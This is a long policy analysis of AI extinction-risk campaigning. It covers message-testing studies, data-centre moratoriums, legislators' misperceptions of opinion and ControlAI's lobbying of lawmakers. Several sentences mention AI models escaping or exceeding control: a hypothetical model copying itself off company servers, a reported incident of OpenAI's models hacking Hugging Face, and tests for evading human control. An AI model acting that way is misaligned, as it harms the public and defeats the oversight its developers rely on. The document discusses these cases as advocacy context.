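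A sceptic could object that the incentives for AI are closer to those of the Kyoto Protocol than the Montreal Protocol. The United States stood to gain $65 for every dollar it spent on CFC cuts, even if no other country acted. If one country stopped developing frontier AI while others continued, it would give up large economic and military benefits, and its people could still die if a rival's model escaped control. Fear of falling behind China already makes many Americans reluctant to slow down.

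The sceptic has the better argument about a halt, which is worth little to a country unless its rivals stop too. The optimist's case is stronger for testing and audits, which cost less and which a government could require of every company that sells in its market, wherever it trains its models. California's law might play the role of the aerosol ban here, but only if developers come to expect stricter rules, as DuPont did in 1986.

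## Extinction warnings compared with warnings of nearer harms

Americans who gave up CFC spray cans in the 1970s were worried about skin cancer, which they could easily picture. AI campaigners can warn people about extinction, which nobody has experienced, or about nearer harms such as lost jobs and chatbots that damage children. The claim that public awareness leads to policy action assumes that extinction warnings raise people's concern and the priority they give the risk. Experiments show that the warnings raise concern, at least straight away. But in the two largest studies that compared messages as reasons to act, extinction ranked last.

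### Do extinction warnings raise concern?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 British people. Some participants read five headlines and short summaries about AI catastrophe. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks changes that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

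| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The effect on beliefs about catastrophe is real but modest. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. Participants could also sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article gives no results for it.

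Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and they found no consistent sign that it does. The drop of 0.42 in May was just short of statistical significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Extinction warnings could still distract regulators and funders, a possibility that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for that possibility either, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown.

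A talk may move people more than headlines do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

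This is weak evidence about the general public because the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker. Within the audience, estimates rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. If the same is true elsewhere, each new campaign will change fewer minds as awareness spreads, because fewer people will be new to the subject.

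Shorter and simpler material may work too. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends stories that are easy to imagine and show how the danger could affect individual people.

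None of these studies reports whether people ranked AI higher relative to other problems. At Harvard, the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" rose from 93% to 96% after the talk, but people could agree without ranking any other problem lower. Americans who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to rank AI among their top issues, so a study of how people rank AI against other problems would be more useful than another study of how concerned they are.

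### Which warnings make people want to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, directly compares extinction warnings with warnings of nearer harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.

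The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often. Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, which is plenty for a reliable ranking.

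Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children. The three messages about children did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six.

The method can rank messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. The test had no group that saw no message, and it recorded what people found compelling, not what they went on to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people would sign a petition with no message, 15% after an extinction message and 20% after a jobs message. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it tripled the number of signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the winning theme works. People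 cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of possible messages about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the overall result for the mental health theme. The division between the themes is partly artificial, because an engineered virus is one of the main ways AI might cause extinction. The weapons messages did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, whom campaigners have often found hard to reach with other warnings about AI.

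The Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations produced the paper, and in it they argue for the strategy that their test supports. This doesn't justify rejecting the ranking, but it would be worth having someone else repeat the test with messages written by people who believe in the extinction warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues also describe two groups they expect to be easiest to mobilise, based on Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI who worry about their own jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older, better off and socially progressive, and worry more about society than about themselves. Six in ten World Guardians think there is too little regulation of AI. Seismic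 chose these groups partly because their members already vote, protest or sign petitions, so their activism isn't evidence that a particular message would prompt them to act.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 British adults. Arguments about environmental damage raised people's willingness to act the most, jobs ranked much lower and extinction came last, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than stated willingness, though it takes far less effort than going to a town meeting.

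Both studies favour replacing extinction warnings, but they differ on which nearer harm to use instead. Jobs was the most effective theme in the American study and did only moderately well in the British one, but the American study didn't test an environmental theme. Social Change Lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to its proposal in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The evidence therefore supports dropping extinction from a petition drive more strongly than it supports choosing any particular nearer harm.

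Job messages also carry a political risk. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines tests of more than a thousand political videos and finds that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. It didn't test whether they raised support for any AI rule. Its sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls baseless. A message that wins votes for Democrats could easily drive away the Republican senators whose votes a safety bill needs.

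### Would rules on nearer harms reduce extinction risk?

Supporters of the nearer-harms strategy argue that it can reduce extreme risks without persuading anyone that those risks exist. They say public anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, leads to safety tests, outside audits and legal liability, which governments can later apply to more dangerous models. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how worries about air pollution and species loss merged into environmental policy. They admit that the strategy could stall at age limits and warning labels.

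California's 2025 child-safety law on companion chatbots requires companies to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. A company could comply fully while its model helped an adult design a virus or copied itself out of the company's computers. Any reduction in extinction risk would have to come later, from regulators and courts that had become used to demanding AI companies' records.

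*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. A campaign that began with the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell helped produce the Act, which is broad and which ministers can extend to new offences. But the additions still concern what people see and do online. California's legislature needed separate bills for its chatbot law and SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, even though it passed both in the same session.

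A data centre moratorium affects extinction risk by limiting computing power, which developers need in enormous amounts to train frontier models. It probably causes a short delay. If a company's computing power would otherwise triple every year and moratoriums reduce it by a quarter, the company falls behind by ln(4/3) ÷ ln 3 = 0.26 years, or about three months. Losing half would set it back about seven and a half months. These figures are invented and assume that the company can't build elsewhere. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make the models safer or to pass a law.

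Moratoriums can also lapse. Ireland's grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts, and the pause ended in December 2025. The Dutch restrictions have been more durable. After a campaign against a Meta data centre in Zeewolde, the Netherlands limited the largest facilities to two sites. The Guardian's *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech* (2026) suggests that communities could block construction to gain leverage for AI safety rules. That could work if residents would accept safety tests in return for allowing construction, but many of them want lower electricity bills or no data centre at all.

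A mandatory test for dangerous capabilities addresses extinction risk directly. Testers would check whether a model could help make a weapon or evade human control, and a regulator could block models that failed. If the test were required only before release, it would not cover unreleased models like the one involved in OpenAI's July breach. To cover them, the test would have to come before a company used a model internally, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes.

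People can support such a test without believing that AI could cause extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message. Participants supported six policies, including tests by the Department of Energy and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In July 2026 Illinois almost unanimously passed the country's first law requiring yearly outside audits of frontier developers, but the law doesn't require an independent test before release.

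The nearer-harms strategy therefore works best when campaigners explicitly ask for capability tests, instead of hoping that a law about children will later be expanded to require them. The main uncertainty is how often they would get these tests. Suppose a jobs campaign mobilises five times as many people as an extinction campaign, and the chance of a law rises in proportion. If 10% of the laws that follow a jobs campaign cover dangerous capabilities, compared with 60% for an extinction campaign, the extinction campaign is slightly more likely to produce such a law (a relative chance of 0.6 against 0.5). If the 10% rises to 15%, the jobs campaign is more likely to produce one (0.75 against 0.6). The message tests help estimate how many more people a jobs campaign would mobilise, but nobody has measured the other numbers.

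### Who would back a pause?

Critics of the nearer-harms strategy reply that it can't deliver the measures they think matter most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone building AI much smarter than humans. It acknowledges that countries would give up useful technology, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might well accept those losses, but a parent who wants safer chatbots has no reason to.

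Polls suggest that this reply is only partly right. In 2023, 59% of 2,407 Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities supported the call for a pause in AI development (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters in an October 2026 study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Far fewer voters think extinction from AI is likely, which means many of these opponents must have other reasons. But people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and support already splits when a question mentions falling behind China. Belief in the risk may matter most for keeping their support once a pause requires them to give something up.

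The events of 2026 have also made extinction warnings easier to believe. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, in July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Engagious changed other parts of the script too and focus groups are small. But both of the comparisons that put extinction last took place before this incident, so they are worth repeating.

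Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents wondering whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up. For those parents, extinction is a worry about their children, but the American message test treated extinction and concern for children as competing themes.

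A more believable warning can still fail if it is poorly explained. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, launched a campaign that includes a video for cinemas. rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. Viewers might confuse superintelligence with the "Super Intelligence" that the Trump administration now promotes. The video mostly persuades people that extinction would be bad, which they already thought.

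### Can extinction warnings do harm?

Frightened people may decide that nothing can be done. SmarterArticles cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. This could be fatalism, or people may keep using chatbots because quitting would make no difference to the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. The nuclear freeze movement is an obvious counterexample, to which they answer that Americans in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through a world war.

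In Social Change Lab's trial, willingness to act was associated with anger much more than with fear or anxiety. Angry people may be more willing to act anyway. But campaigners could test whether a warning that names the companies taking the risk and a law that would stop them prompts more action than one that describes only how everyone might die.

Another worry is that extinction warnings advertise AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that they can also serve as claims that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Critics of the 2023 open letters noted that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. Such an advertising effect is more plausible for investors than for voters, given that conservatives in the July focus groups were unmoved by the executives' warnings. But campaigners can lose allies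 over the suspicion alone. One commenter on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* said they would join a movement about AI's visible harms, but not one solely about extinction, partly because they thought it would help the companies' marketing.

The most serious possibility is that warnings speed up the race. In a 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That year they helped found OpenAI, creating another competitor partly because they were worried about the danger. A government could reason the same way about China.

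*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, if they think losing control would be bad enough. As an invented example, suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and losing control of AI at −1,000, and thinks it has an even chance of winning. Racing is then worth 50 − 1,000p, where p is the probability of losing control. If p is 2%, racing is worth 30, which is better than the 0 it gets if everyone stops. If p is 10%, racing is worth −50, so a halt looks better.

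A warning encourages a race if it convinces officials only that AI will be powerful, and discourages one if it convinces them that nobody can control it. Rival governments have to be convinced of the lack of control too. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

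## What lawmakers know and how constituents reach them

Campaigners can also warn lawmakers directly. When they say that "awareness" is too low, they may mean that the public doesn't know about AI extinction risk, that lawmakers don't know about it, or that lawmakers don't know what their voters want done about it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a senator may have read a lot about AI escaping human control but wrongly believe that her constituents would resent new rules for AI companies, while a colleague may know that his voters want rules but not know why people talk about extinction.

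Each gap in knowledge needs a different remedy. Articles and podcasts inform the public, briefings inform lawmakers about the risk, and polls, letters and phone calls show lawmakers what voters think. If a senator understands the risk but misjudges what her voters think, reaching more podcast listeners won't help unless some of them contact her office.

### How well politicians know their voters

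American politicians can badly misjudge their constituents' opinions. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) used 3,765 surveys collected in 2012 and 2014, mostly from state legislators and people running for state legislatures. The surveys asked what share of constituents supported various policies, and the paper compared the answers with estimates of real opinion in each district. Across nine issues, politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were. The error exceeded 20 percentage points on some issues, including gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that constituents opposed it by three to one.

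A likely reason is that politicians judge opinion partly by who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member. In an evenly divided district, that difference alone would make Republicans 58% of the people a member heard from. Broockman and Ryan found that people also prefer to contact legislators of their own party, so a Republican member would hear from even more Republicans. The evidence that this contact causes politicians' errors about opinion is only suggestive, and Broockman and Skovron expected that protests against President Trump might shrink or reverse those errors.

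Politicians knew roughly how support in their district compared with other districts, but their guesses were too conservative nearly everywhere.

Lawmakers could easily make similar mistakes about voters' views on AI, since many hear more from companies than from voters. But correcting these mistakes might not help campaigners much. A senator who saw accurate polls would learn that most voters want safety rules for AI companies but few rank AI among their top issues. She might feel safer voting for a safety bill but no more inclined to work on one.

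Campaigners may misjudge the public too. Grossmann's podcast summary *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Alexander Furnas, who found that unelected insiders, including officials, lobbyists and media figures, overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

### What happens when legislators hear from voters

For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

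However, New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the groups were small, and legislators could have passed the results to colleagues in the other half. Coppock (2015) initially estimated in *Information Spillovers* that such sharing made the total effect twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. After other researchers found a mistake in the analysis, Coppock published a correction, concluding that the experiment was too small to detect sharing.

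In a later and much larger test, *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at data on their constituents' views. According to a summary by PoliSciData, only 11% accepted in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, and those who looked did not become more accurate. The New Mexico legislators may have used their figures because they related to an upcoming decision, whereas Kalla and Porter's data came from a general survey of public opinion. For AI campaigners, this suggests that sending legislators a short poll of their district in the week of a vote would work better than publishing a large national poll.

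Phone calls from constituents can also influence how legislators vote, at least on an issue that gets little public attention. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Cole ran during a Michigan health group's 2011 campaign for a bill requiring every public school to adopt a policy against bullying. They randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls from constituents or about 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a description of the bill, and connected those who were willing directly to their legislator's office.

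*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) found that legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote, or roughly one extra vote for every eight legislators called. Getting 65 calls had no more effect than getting 22. *Writing your representatives* reports an earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire, in which an average of three emails per legislator had an effect of 20 percentage points.

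The Michigan effect probably wouldn't apply to the US Senate. If it did, calls to every member would add about 12 votes, twice as many as the 2013 background checks amendment needed. But state legislators rarely hear from constituents, so a few calls stand out. The bullying bill also got little news coverage, and although some Republicans opposed it, the parties had no clear positions. Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent and partisan issues. In 2023, AI was probably more like the Michigan case than it is now, and a state bill on audits is still more like it than anything in Congress.

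The experiments also can't show whether calls would get a bill to the floor, because legislators in New Mexico and Michigan were already going to vote. Frontier AI bills in Congress have mostly stalled before reaching a floor vote, and 12 extra votes don't help a bill that is never scheduled for one. Experiments on scheduling would be very hard to run because they need many people making the same decision, and usually only a committee chair and a few party leaders decide which bills advance.

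### The case for persuading lawmakers directly

A campaign that can't reach voters in every district might do better to persuade the few people who decide. The head of the French think tank CeSIA makes this case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which divides policymakers by how far they have come:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
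- Level 2: actively pushing for measures to prevent one.
- Level 3: pushing even at some cost, or without allies.

The essay estimates that most of the top 100 to 1,000 policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the risk, so many may be below Level 0. Its author also guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums were below Level 0. By his count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as humans by mid-2026, which put them at Level 0 or 1. He counted about three at Level 3.

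The estimate about the world's top 1,000 policymakers comes from one person's meetings, not from interviews with a sample of them. His work has mostly been in Europe and international bodies. The people who agreed to meet him may have been more interested in AI safety than those who refused, in which case the real figures are worse. Or they may have been officials from fields where few people had reason to know about it.

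Even taken at face value, the numbers support a less pessimistic conclusion than the argument based on them. If a third of the policymakers he met were below Level 0, up to two thirds already knew that serious people were worried. Those policymakers would still need to believe the risk is real or make it a priority.

The count for Congress is better evidence, because other people can check public statements. The 40 members were almost evenly split between the parties, which is encouraging for anyone who needs 60 votes in the Senate. But the essay's claim that their number doubles about every five and a half months doesn't fit its starting point of "a handful" in early 2023. Going from five members to 40 takes three doublings, which over about 40 months is roughly one every 13 months. Growth may have been faster recently. Amram later counted 162 members, but with a broader definition, and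 some of those members are new.

Public statements are a poor guide to what lawmakers believe, because some worried members keep quiet and others repeat a line that polls well. A confidential survey would be more useful if it asked lawmakers and their senior staff how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, where they rank it among their other concerns, and how they think their voters would answer. The results would show which kind of awareness is missing.

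### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has made the largest attempt to persuade lawmakers directly. Its staff request meetings with lawmakers, explain the risk of extinction, and ask them to support a public statement. The fullest account of the British campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza wrote with a colleague from a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare.

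ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff doing this work. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters. Nearly half of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met its staff later signed. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, a page from August, still gives the number of supporters as "over 125", so the total has not obviously grown since May.

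Of the 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and can't vote on laws at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. By comparison, 64% of MPs backed Friends of the Earth's call for a climate law, although they had only added their names to a parliamentary motion.

A success rate of nearly one in two also looks high compared with the CeSIA essay's own evidence on persuasion. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single meeting with an official will do almost nothing. Perhaps the politicians who accepted ControlAI's invitation were already receptive. The statement was also fairly easy to sign, because it called for binding British regulation of the most powerful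 AI systems, which Labour had promised before it won power. ControlAI later moved towards asking for a ban, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

In Britain, briefings produced far more supporters than constituents' emails did. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to 5 to 10 signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with two or three meetings per signature. The Michigan calls were much more effective than these emails, probably because they asked for a vote on a particular bill that was about to come up. But the emails used few of the campaign's resources, and they may have made some politicians more willing to meet.

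The campaign has led to action in Parliament, but not to a law. The House of Lords held two debates. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and MPs from three parties sponsored it. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, and such bills almost never become law without the government's help.

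The letter's signatories included 15 former ministers, but current ministers have to make the decision. ControlAI has mostly briefed politicians outside the government. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list about 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee has briefed more than 135 of roughly 430 national lawmakers since July 2025, and over 40 lawmakers publicly support the campaign, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). ControlAI says its work prompted a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, at which its staff testified (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*).

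The American campaign has reached more congressional staff than members. By May 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and staff in more than 90 offices. ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. If all of those had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 365 on average. If the pattern in Michigan applies to Congress, most of the effect came from the first few messages each member received.

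Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would ban superintelligence, as ControlAI wants. The bill followed both the briefings and OpenAI's July breach, so its timing can't show whether the briefings contributed.

The British results are still useful evidence against one version of the awareness claim, that politicians won't take the risk seriously until the public does. In the summer of 2024, only about 9% of British adults would name AI as a possible cause of extinction. Dozens of MPs and peers then signed a statement about that risk, mostly after a meeting and without much pressure from voters.

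### Alarmed lawmakers who don't legislate

Many lawmakers already sound worried but have still not passed a law. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Dave Min's website, describes an April discussion in a House subcommittee. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that AI would outpace lawmakers with disastrous results, then said, "I don't have faith in this institution" to put sensible limits in place.

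By September, AI was near the top of Congress's agenda, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, but no safety law followed. Since many lawmakers are no longer ignorant of the issue, this suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle to action.

People who favour briefings can reply that lawmakers, like voters, may say they are alarmed about an issue without making it a priority. A committee chair might have time to push five bills this year. If a briefing moves AI safety from twentieth on her list to eighth, she may give a speech about it and add her name to a colleague's bill, but she will not push a bill on it herself. If another briefing moved it to fourth, she would. On this view, briefings are persuading lawmakers, but not yet enough.

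The April discussion fits this reply fairly well. Members who had come to talk about AI also raised pornographic images, the war in Iran, data security and the climate. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know how districts could attract AI companies. A commenter on the CeSIA essay proposed a longer ladder, with separate steps for private concern, public concern, a first action, and regular effort despite real harm to one's political standing. The essay's author agreed. Most of the alarmed members seem to be somewhere in the middle of that ladder.

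But the reply can explain any amount of inaction, because one can always say that a lawmaker who did nothing wasn't worried enough. Testing it would require measuring how highly lawmakers prioritize AI safety separately from results, for instance by recording whether they give up another bill, a donor or a good relationship with their party's leaders for it.

Some lawmakers do prioritize the issue but are also stuck, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are over state laws. Lawmakers' awareness therefore matters most when whoever controls the legislative timetable has not yet thought about the risk. In Congress, that could include some of the Democrats who take over committees in January.
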